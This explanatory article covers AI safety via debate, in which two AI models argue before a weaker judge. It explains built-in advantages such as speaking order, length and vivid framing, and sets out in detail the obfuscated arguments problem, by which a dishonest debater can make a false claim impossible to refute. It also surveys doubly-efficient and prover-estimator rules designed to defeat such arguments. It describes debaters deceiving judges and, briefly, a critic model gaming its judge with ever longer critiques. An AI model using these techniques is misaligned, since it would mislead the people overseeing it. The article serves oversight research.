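# The Obfuscated Arguments Problem and Other Built-in Advantages for One Side of a Debate

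## What it means for one side of a debate to have a built-in advantage

In AI research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do picks a winner. Researchers study it as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. It helps only if good answers tend to win. A side has a built-in advantage if it wins more often for reasons other than the quality of its answer, such as making claims that take far longer to rebut than to make, having the last word, or arguing a case that is easier to picture.

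### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. People can train an AI system by showing it what to do or by grading what it does, but both methods fail when the work is too complicated to grade. Someone who would never spot a flaw in a plan may still recognise it at once when another party points it out, so the paper proposes training AI systems to point out such flaws.

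Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides who said the most useful true things. One debater's win is the other's loss. A single AI system plays both sides over many games and learns from the verdicts, much as Go programs learned by playing themselves. In the proposal's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins, and the judge can decide this without already knowing how passport offices work.

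The case for training AI through debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, telling the truth is the best way to win, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest, but if it is false, the same training produces skilled deceivers. Irving and colleagues offered the claim as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

Recent evidence gives some support to the idea that debate favors the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates on scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most of the public. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while people who questioned a single AI adviser did not improve. AI judges weaker than the debaters gained little in most settings. People still got more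 than two in five verdicts wrong after the debate, so influences other than the truth could still have affected many of their judgments.

### The argument tree

Suppose a person has $100,000 to give away and hears two AI advocates. One asks the person to pay for an operation that will save the life of Hanna, a six-year-old with a liver disease. The other asks the person to buy a filter for the water supply of a region with five million people. Each resident has a three in a million risk of dying from a contaminant in the water, and the filter would lower that risk to two in a million.

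The filter's advocate might open with the claim that the filter will save more lives than the operation. Three smaller claims support it:

1. The filter lowers each resident's risk of death by one in a million.
2. Five million people drink the water.
3. The operation saves one life at most.

If all three are true, the filter prevents an average of five deaths, compared with one, and the main claim follows. Each smaller claim splits in turn, and the whole structure is called an argument tree. The claim about risk depends on how much of the contaminant the filter removes and how deadly the contaminant is, and those depend on particular measurements. The splitting stops at claims simple enough for the judge to check, such as a line in a laboratory report.

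The judge never reads the whole argument. The opposing debater picks the claim that looks false, and the debate continues down that branch alone. If only 500,000 people drink the water, the filter prevents half a death on average and the case fails, even if its other branches are sound. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, described one debater as having a tree in mind and the other as searching it for a flawed leaf. When a capable opponent who badly wants to win reaches a leaf and finds no flaw, the judge has some reason to trust the rest of the tree.

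Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this. A judge who can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify solutions to problems in the class NP. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger. In one of their examples, Alice counts the primes below a huge number, stating a total for the whole range and for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of her counts for the halves is wrong too, and Bob names it. By halving repeatedly, they cut a range of a billion numbers down to a single number in about thirty rounds, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. The proof assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong.

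### The swap test

One side of a debate has an advantage if, when two equally skilled debaters repeatedly argue and swap sides, that side wins more than half the time whoever argues for it. Part of this advantage may come from being right, which debate should reward, and the built-in advantage is the rest.

On questions with known answers, an experimenter can separate the two. Take some feature, such as speaking last, and give it to the honest debater in half the debates and to the dishonest debater in the other half. Call the honest debater's win rate *h*₁ with the feature and *h*₀ when the opponent has it. Then

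- the advantage of being right is (*h*₁ + *h*₀)/2 − 1/2, and
- the advantage of the feature is (*h*₁ − *h*₀)/2.

The 2018 proposal reports a small experiment whose results fit this scheme. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and debated which digit it was before a third program, the judge, which could not see the image. One argued for the real digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, four in all. When the dishonest program could change its answer during the game, the honest program won 68.4% of games when it moved last and 51.0% when it moved first. Relative to an even chance of winning, being right therefore added 9.7 percentage points and moving last added 8.7. When the dishonest program had to commit to one digit at the start, the honest program's win rates rose to 86.7% and 83.8%, respectively. This rule change raised the advantage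 of being right to about 35 points and cut the advantage of moving last to about 1.5, though revealing pixels is very different from arguing in words.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, applied the same logic to rhetoric. They had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to influence how people read the rest. That side accused the true culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 points toward the side with the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none against the side using it, so these devices may have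 less effect in general.

Having two copies of one AI model debate each other does not ensure that both sides are argued with equal skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models and found each more persuasive when it defended the position it had favoured beforehand. Because two copies of a model share its leanings, both will argue the same side better, and that side appears stronger than it is. Swapping the copies doesn't correct this, so a fair test needs debaters whose leanings differ.

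### Where the advantage comes from

One source of advantage is that refuting a claim can take much more work than making it. Hanna's advocate can say in a sentence that the study behind the risk estimate is unreliable, and a proper answer may take pages of epidemiology that the judge cannot follow. Worse, a debater may build an argument so large that the opponent knows it contains an error but cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed new rules against it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

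The format of the debate is another source of advantage. When debaters speak in turn, nobody answers the last speech, and in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues the AI judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Human judges in the detective study showed the opposite pattern. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap may reflect which stories were harder. Length matters too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. In early runs the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem until the team capped its word count.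 A format can also demand more proof from one side, as when the filter's advocate must defend three claims and the opponent has to refute only one.

An advantage that comes from speaking first or second is fairly easy to remove once someone has measured it. Irving and colleagues suggested having both debaters speak at the same time, running the debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged debater bonus points, as the second player gets in Go.

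An advantage that comes from content is harder to remove, because it belongs to the answer itself and remains when the debaters swap seats. Hanna has a name, an age and an illness that anyone can picture, while nobody will ever learn who the five people saved by the filter would be. Her advocate can also start from a premise the audience already holds, that one should save a sick child when one can, while the filter's advocate must first persuade them to reason from averages. Irving and colleagues worried about both effects. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A judge may also cling to an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has exposed another of the same debater's points as misleading. Under the rules of the game, that exposure should be enough for the debater to lose. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*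 (Irving and Askell, 2019) left open whether people judge calm debates better than emotional ones, and noted that the counterintuitive answer could be correct.

### When the question is what to value

So far the question has had a right answer, even if the judge did not know it. But even if the filter would prevent five deaths on average and the operation one, it doesn't follow that the person with the $100,000 should spend it on the filter. They must also decide whether preventing five deaths among strangers matters more than saving a child's life for certain. Working through questions like this and deciding which of one's values to keep is called value reflection. AI advocates could help by making the best case for each position.

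The case for debate is weaker when the dispute is about values. Debate was motivated by the hope that lying is hard, but in a dispute about values both advocates can state only facts, draw only fair inferences and still disagree, so that difficulty would favour neither. The argument tree also ends differently. A claim about the water supply can be traced down to a measurement, while a claim about how much a stranger's life should count rests on something the judge either accepts or does not.

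Above all, there is no answer key. Irving and Askell describe a possible standard, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It is roughly the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out to them. Nobody has reached that state, so nobody can check a verdict against it. Irving and Askell note that researchers cannot measure whether a debate produced the correct answer without a source of truth, and they advise starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows. Kenton and colleagues did this when they chose mathematics as a testing ground, though they list value judgments among the tasks for which people will need debate most.

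Without the answer key, the swap test can still show that one position wins more often, but it can't measure the advantage of being right, because that formula requires knowing which debater was honest. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and in the version with simultaneous speeches each model argued both positions. Over 24 verdicts per question, the AI judge chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average, compared with about 58% expected from coin flips. The experimenters suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this consistency. The winning positions may also have been easier to argue, or simply better, and the win rates don't show which explanation is right.

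A person judging between Hanna and the filter faces a version of this difficulty in interpreting their own reactions. A judge in a factual debate makes a mistake if a vivid story sways them, but in a debate about values, the pull of Hanna's story may be either a bias the person would want to correct or one of the values they set out to examine.

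## How a false argument can be impossible to refute

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, where the debater in Bob's position doesn't know which part is wrong. They had run into these arguments while holding debates about physics problems.

An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, but finding its flaw would take more computation than either debater can manage, even if both know that a flaw exists. Even the debater who made the argument doesn't know where the flaw is. An opponent overwhelmed with many weak claims could refute each one given more time, but would need an absurd amount of time to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

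Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate can require impossible amounts of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations, and that the result looks much like honest argument. Barnes told Filan that the team had written and examined a number of these arguments, but had not firmly shown by experiment that the strategy works in general.

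Under the usual rules, a debater must identify a flaw to defeat an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that obfuscation therefore lets a dishonest debater force a draw. Barnes said in the interview that draws worried her team as much as losses, because nobody can use a procedure in which most debates end in a draw.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and Bob claims that it is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller numbers.

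Bob can prove his claim without finding the factors. For example, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by any prime *p* above 2 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Bob runs a test of this kind and adds a two-step proof that it is reliable. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test identifies composites correctly.

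Alice picks a number X and answers with two claims of her own:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

Alice chooses X so that neither claim looks more likely to be false than the other. Bob knows that at least one is false. If he could reliably pick a false one, he could keep doing so with a new X inside the remaining range and find a factor in about a thousand rounds. Nobody knows a practical way to find one on an ordinary computer. If Bob guesses instead, his chance of ending up at a factor is roughly that of correctly calling a thousand coin flips in a row. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a version in which Alice cuts the range into several intervals at once and claims that none contains a factor, which leaves Bob no better off.

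The example depends on factoring being hard, and factoring has been getting easier. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how a researcher at Anthropic used an AI model and idle processors to factor an 896-bit number. The 2,048-bit number RSA-2048 remains out of reach for conventional computers. Experts whom Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A fast way to factor would invalidate this example, but the general problem would remain because it needs only some question that neither debater can answer.

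Bob can only say that one of Alice's two claims must be wrong, because his own proof is good. Alice can say the same about the two steps of his proof. If they keep splitting claims into smaller ones, each argument leads to a small claim that one debater calls correct and the other says has a slight chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to defeat a real debate. The proof behind the test is fairly short, and Bob could persuade the judge that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then support Bob's proof, while his failure to find a factor would count for very little. They worried more about arguments in which the judge can't see such a difference in difficulty.

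### One false claim among 1,024

Their appendix has a construction in formal logic that works for any false statement, which they call F. Alice chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true as far as either debater can tell. It might be that some digit of pi, too far out for anyone to have computed, is even. She then makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". In logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Claims (1) and (2) together prove F. Since F is false, one of them must be false. If A is true, it is claim (2), and if A is false, it is claim (1). Bob can work this out, but he can't tell which claim to attack without knowing whether A is true.

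Whichever he attacks, Alice splits it again with the help of a new uncertain statement. She defends (1) with a statement B:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

She defends (2) with a statement C:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose first that A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because anything implies a true statement. But A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, and (2.2) is true because its premise is false. If C is false, then for the same reasons (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false.

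Now suppose that A is false. Then A ⇒ F is automatically true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2), because A ⇒ F is the conclusion of both. Exactly one of the subclaims under claim (1) is false, which is (1.1) if B is true and (1.2) if B is false.

| | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | false | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | false |
| A false, B true | false | true | true | true |
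| A false, B false | true | false | true | true |

Every row contains exactly one false claim. If A, B and C are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, each of the four claims has a one in four chance of being false.

Alice can keep splitting claims in this way. Splitting a true claim gives two true claims, and splitting a false one gives one true and one false. Each level therefore doubles the number of claims at the bottom, but only one of them is false. After ten levels there are 2^10 = 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks 100 different ones has about a 10% chance of finding the error. The judge would need 512 checks for an even chance of finding it. After twenty levels there are more than a million claims, and a judge who checks 100 finds the false one in about one of every 10,000 debates.

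Alice has little extra work to do, because the debate follows a single branch. She needs only one uncertain statement per level, which comes to ten for the tree with 1,024 ends.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build such an argument in ordinary language rather than from digits of pi. The debater looks for a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would use and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and repeats the procedure on whichever part the opponent attacks.

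Suppose, for instance, that the contaminant in the water supply is harmless, and that both advocates know this from experience with thousands of similar chemicals. The filter's advocate says that districts with more of the contaminant have more liver disease. That could easily be true of a harmless chemical if the affected districts are also poorer. The mistake is therefore either in the claim about the districts or in the inference that the contaminant causes the disease. Hanna's advocate knows that there is a mistake but would need health records from the whole region to say which one. If the debate turns to the districts, the filter's advocate can cite a survey, and then the error might be in the claim about what the survey found or in the claim that its methods were sound.

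### What the judge sees

Such arguments are hard to handle because honest arguments can look like them. A true conclusion may also need a long argument in which every step has to hold. Suppose Bob gives an honest argument with 1,024 necessary steps, and Alice replies that there is an error in it somewhere, though she can't say where. The judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks an error is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and another who thinks an error is likely enough to reject it. The judge would see the same thing if Alice had given the argument and Bob had objected.

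Checking steps barely helps the judge, because every step in the honest argument is correct and almost every step in the dishonest one is too. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, then checks 100 of the 1,024 steps and finds no error. An honest argument always passes this test and a dishonest one passes it 90% of the time, so the judge should be about 53% confident that the argument is honest. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 970 checks. By then the debate has saved the judge almost no work, and Barnes and Christiano note that both sides might as well write out their whole arguments and have an AI model trained to imitate a human checker read every line.

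That calculation assumes the judge never misjudges a step. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each step and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only about 36% sure that all 1,024 are correct. A long honest argument can therefore lose even when no one has found an error in it.

For debate to fail in this way, several things have to be true together:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and only a small number of bad steps make the argument invalid.
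2. The argument is so large that checking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a bad one.
3. Neither debater knows where the bad steps are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
4. Some honest arguments have the same form. Their conclusions are true, but a few errors would be enough to sink them, they are too large to search, and a dishonest debater can claim that they contain errors nobody can find.
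5. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

The factoring example doesn't meet the fifth condition, because Bob can explain why an error in his proof would be easy to find. In other cases he may not be able to explain this. Errors in his argument might be hard to find, or he might not know whether they would be. He might also know that they would be easy to find, but only because he has seen many similar arguments that the judge hasn't seen.

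The first condition rules out many arguments that draw on a lot of evidence. An argument that can survive many errors can't be false because of one hidden error, so a false one is much easier to detect. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who accepts a claim if most of the sound papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. If her claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong or miscounted, so a random check catches her about a quarter of the time, and ten checks catch her more than nine times in ten. But if she cites only 50 of the 99, one bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and ten checks would find it only one time in five.

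### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

Complexity theory gives a rough measure of how much obfuscated arguments weaken debate. Theorists group problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. They usually treat work as feasible if it grows polynomially, so that doubling the size multiplies the work by no more than some fixed factor. Exponential growth is much faster, since each extra digit of input multiplies the work. Barnes and Christiano use three classes of problems to describe what debate can verify.

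- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is to decide which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.
- NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked step by step, but the proof may be exponentially long. For an input of 300 binary digits, it might have 2^300 steps, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.
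- MA contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof of feasible length that an ordinary checker can verify in feasible time. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is a wizard who can compute anything but may be lying, and he hands over one written proof. Arthur checks it, may toss coins to help him do so, and must reach the right verdict with high probability.

Most theorists believe that MA is much smaller than the other two.

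The 2018 proof covered the problems in PSPACE, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that these are exactly the problems plain debate can certify in a feasible number of rounds. Barnes and Christiano then extended the result to NEXP with a rule called cross-examination. The rule saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question this copy, which knows nothing of the debate since then. Like suspects questioned in separate rooms, the debater and its copy will reliably give matching answers only if the debater settled on one story in advance. The extension to NEXP raised the hope that debate could verify any answer supported by an argument whose individual steps a person can follow, even if the whole argument were far too long to read.

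Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected to build such debaters, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that trained models could compactly represent problems that look enormous to people, and unpack only the parts a judge needed to see. They came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater can do only a feasible amount of computation, a judge can in general trust only conclusions in MA.

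The drop occurs because the judge trusts the unopened branches on the assumption that Bob would have picked a bad one if there were one. If Bob can't find the bad branch, the judge learns almost nothing about the other branches from his choice. The judge can then trust only an argument that a debater can write out in full for someone to check, as Merlin does. To solve the problem, one reader of the post proposed that each debater write a complete argument in terms the judge understands, and that the opponent quote any passage that lacks support. This works only for arguments short enough to write down.

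The same loss appears when arguments are of modest rather than exponential size. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, considers models that solve problems through shortcuts learned in training, which people cannot judge directly. Suppose that a model needs 1,000 steps to reach an answer and that justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full justification has a million steps. If Bob knows which step is wrong, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, Alice writes out the 1,000 that support it, and Bob picks one of those for the judge to check. The debate then takes 2,000 written steps, and the judge checks only one. If Bob does not know which step is wrong, Alice has to expand all of them, which takes the full million steps.

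Human experts are in a similar position. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify 90% confidence to a layperson at every step. An expert may rely on concepts that shorten the reasoning and trust them because they have worked in the past, but a layperson lacks those concepts and hasn't seen them work.

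### Questions split among many helpers

The problem also affects methods that have no opponent. In iterated distillation and amplification, which Christiano also proposed, a person answers a hard question by giving smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can split those up in the same way. If the question is where to go on vacation, one copy might look up flights while another checks passport rules. Since people can't be copied, an AI model learns to imitate a person answering small questions. A person working with several copies of this model can answer larger questions, and a new model then learns to imitate the team. Each repetition adds a level to the tree of questions.

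When a question is split among helpers, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes parts the model can't answer. Suppose someone asks whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the first helper splits this into whether it has a factor below X and whether it has one above. Other helpers split the ranges further, until each range is so small that it is extremely unlikely to contain a factor, and the helpers at the bottom answer no. Combined, these answers lead to the wrong conclusion that the number is prime, though no helper lied and nearly every answer at the bottom was correct. The final answer would have been right if the first helper had thought of using a primality test.

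A supervisor who looks only at the top of the tree sees a conclusion and smaller answers that support it, whether the split was good or bad. As in debate, telling a good split from a bad one may require expanding the whole tree. Debate at least has an opponent who may know the answer is wrong, even if the opponent can't show where.

### Can the honest debater call the argument suspicious?

If Bob can't find the error, he could attack the kind of argument Alice is using. Barnes and Christiano considered two warning signs he might point to, but found that honest arguments often have them too.

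Honest arguments can also show the two signs that Alice's argument may be obfuscated. The first is that her argument isn't the reason she, or anyone else, came to believe the answer. An honest debater who reached an answer through intuition or a practised shortcut also has to construct a different argument for the judge. The second is that the argument is long and complicated and depends on every step, which is true of many honest arguments. Experts can miss an error in such an argument for a long time. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong.

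Bob could instead open a debate about the suspicion itself. He would argue that Alice's method tends to hide mistakes, and the judge would decide that question before returning to the original one. This works in the factoring case, where Bob can state his reasons. But an expert's suspicion often comes from practice. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, yet have no argument to support that feeling. A judge who has never solved such a problem then has only one debater's word against the other's. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that an argument looked fishy, because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

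AI models may have the same difficulty to a greater degree, since much of their knowledge comes from patterns in huge amounts of data. Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it worked on each half of the data and invite the opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater has a record of how the rule did on each example, so the honest debater's own argument contains claims that nobody in the debate can check.

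This reply to the objection is stronger the less the judge knows about the subject, but it doesn't show that dishonest debaters can build convincing obfuscated arguments on every subject. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that such arguments are quite hard to construct, because the chance of error has to be spread thinly over a great many claims. That is easy with prime factors but may be hard on other subjects, where a lie could soon contradict something else the debater has said. Another comment in the same exchange distinguished weaker cases, in which a debater with more time finds a better answer. In those cases, the judge could give Bob more computing power and see whether the verdict changes, whereas with factoring, extra effort doesn't help until it suddenly produces a factor.

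The 2024 post also tries to give Bob a way to show that his suspicion is justified. When Alice claims to know that a range contains no factors of RSA-2048, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about their product. Bob already knows the factors, so if the copy wrongly claims to know that a range contains none, he can prove it wrong. If the copy admits that it can't tell, that casts doubt on Alice's claim to know about RSA-2048.

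This works in general only if Bob can make questions whose answers he already knows and Alice can't tell them from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on a hash function, a procedure that scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can control the result. Suppose the question is to find an input whose scrambled form meets some fixed target. Bob can't prepare an example with a known answer, because finding one is as hard as the question itself. If the target may vary, he can pick an input, scramble it and use the result as the target. The method also needs some assurance that the questions are equally difficult, so that being unable to answer one is evidence of being unable to answer the other. The researchers did not know how to state that condition in a useful form.

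Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. Later work has solved part of the problem. The rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) make such arguments lose on average, and Li and colleagues have since strengthened that guarantee. But under the 2025 rules, honest debaters also lose if their only available arguments are fragile, because the procedure can't distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one.

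## Debate rules meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy

Under the original rules, Bob can't beat an obfuscated argument because he has to name a false claim and has no way to find one. To spare him that task, researchers have proposed having Alice write out her whole argument for him to read, letting Bob answer with probabilities, or letting him pick a claim at random. All of these make obfuscation less effective, but they also make it harder to win with some honest arguments.

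### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater, Alice, starts by writing out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

In the tree with 1,024 claims at the bottom, Alice must then commit to every claim before she sees which branch Bob attacks. Bob can go through them until he reaches the false one, which takes him about as long as it took her to write them. The researchers call this doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs far less. The honest debater can win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

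The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. One of the researchers' examples is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Every passage has to be right, but a person needs to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences.

Another version of the rules allows for noisy judges, since people often disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because it has a clear flaw. She states what share of people would see the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob objects, a group of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her figure.

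Small errors in such figures can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number K. If each figure is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K, so an argument with K = 10 needs 100 times as many as one with K = 1. Even at K = 1, the published protocol requires millions of human judgments on the disputed step.

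The main burden of doubly-efficient debate falls on the debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large program. Under the 2018 rules, the system would have to explain only the part that its opponent questions, but under doubly-efficient debate it has to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some answers also have no written justification that people could check even with a great deal of time, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key limitation of their results.

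The judge may need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues count how many binary digits the judge has to read. Suppose a computation has a million steps, each of which combines two earlier results into a new one-digit result. Alice writes down all million results, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from the two it depends on. Naming one place out of a million takes 20 digits. The judge reads those 20, then Alice's result at that place and the two results it depends on, for a total of 23. For a computation with *s* steps, log₂ *s* + 3 digits are enough.

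They also prove that if the right answer depends on every digit of an *n*-digit input, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* digits, or about 20 for an input of a million digits. Letting the judge check places at random barely lowers this number. But these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and how much a judge must read when the debaters' computing power is limited is still an open question.

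### Answering with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to splitting claims one branch at a time, but Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing code when the programmer has written an entire task as one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer may not know either. The reviewer can still reasonably doubt that the code works.

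Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small opening payment if it matches her answer. Each round has six steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the current claim into *q* subclaims. A rule that everyone knows in advance turns the answers to the subclaims into a verdict on the claim. It might be that the claim is true if most of the subclaims are.
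3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns these labels into a verdict of 1 for true or 0 for false.
5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by a factor that grows from round to round. If she said "too high", she receives the earlier probability minus the verdict, multiplied by the same factor. Bob loses whatever she gains, and gains whatever she loses.
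6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round begins with Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgment replaces the random verdict. This is the only human judgment in the debate.

Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that the contaminant in the water is deadly, and Bob puts the probability at 30%. She calls this too low and splits the claim into three studies, at least two of which must be sound and show harm. If Bob gives each study an independent 90% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that at least two do is 97%. That contradicts his 30%, and Alice gains an average of 0.67 before the multiplier. To stay consistent, Bob would have to give each study only about a 36% chance. Alice then picks a study and calls 36% too low. If a person finds that the study is sound and shows harm, she gains 0.64.

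Now suppose Alice is lying and uses an obfuscated argument. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a one in ten chance of being false. These probabilities agree with his earlier estimate that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

She then has to pick a subclaim, which Bob considers 90% likely to be true. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the one case where it is false. With *q* subclaims, her average gain is

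(1 − 1/*q*) × 1/*q* − 1/*q* × (1 − 1/*q*) = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns her zero on average. She could gain only if she knew better than Bob where the error was, and she doesn't know that in an obfuscated argument.

The same response works against the tree with 1,024 ends. Bob splits his doubt evenly at each level, so he gives the last claim a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. Alice gains about a thousandth of a point in almost every debate and loses almost a whole point in the rare one that ends at the false claim. She also misses the opening reward, because Bob started out sure that her answer was wrong.

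### What the protocol guarantees

The main theorem has two parts, which use the number of levels *d* and the stability number ρ (rho).

- Completeness: suppose Alice answers honestly, can answer every subclaim correctly, and has an argument stable enough for the chosen ρ. Then she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob of comparable ability can hold her average earnings to *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin of error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power.

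Alice therefore earns the full reward if she is always right and about half as much if she is right half the time, so training her to earn more also trains her to answer correctly. Soundness doesn't require her argument to be stable, because instability can prevent a true answer from being rewarded but can't cause a false one to be rewarded. This is why the researchers say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

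With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns only 1/256 of a point on average, and η has to be well below that for the difference to be detectable in training. A second theorem covers training that settles into an equilibrium. For it to guarantee that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong in this example, stable arguments must exist for all but about one in 25,600 questions, and Alice must be able to answer all their subclaims equally reliably.

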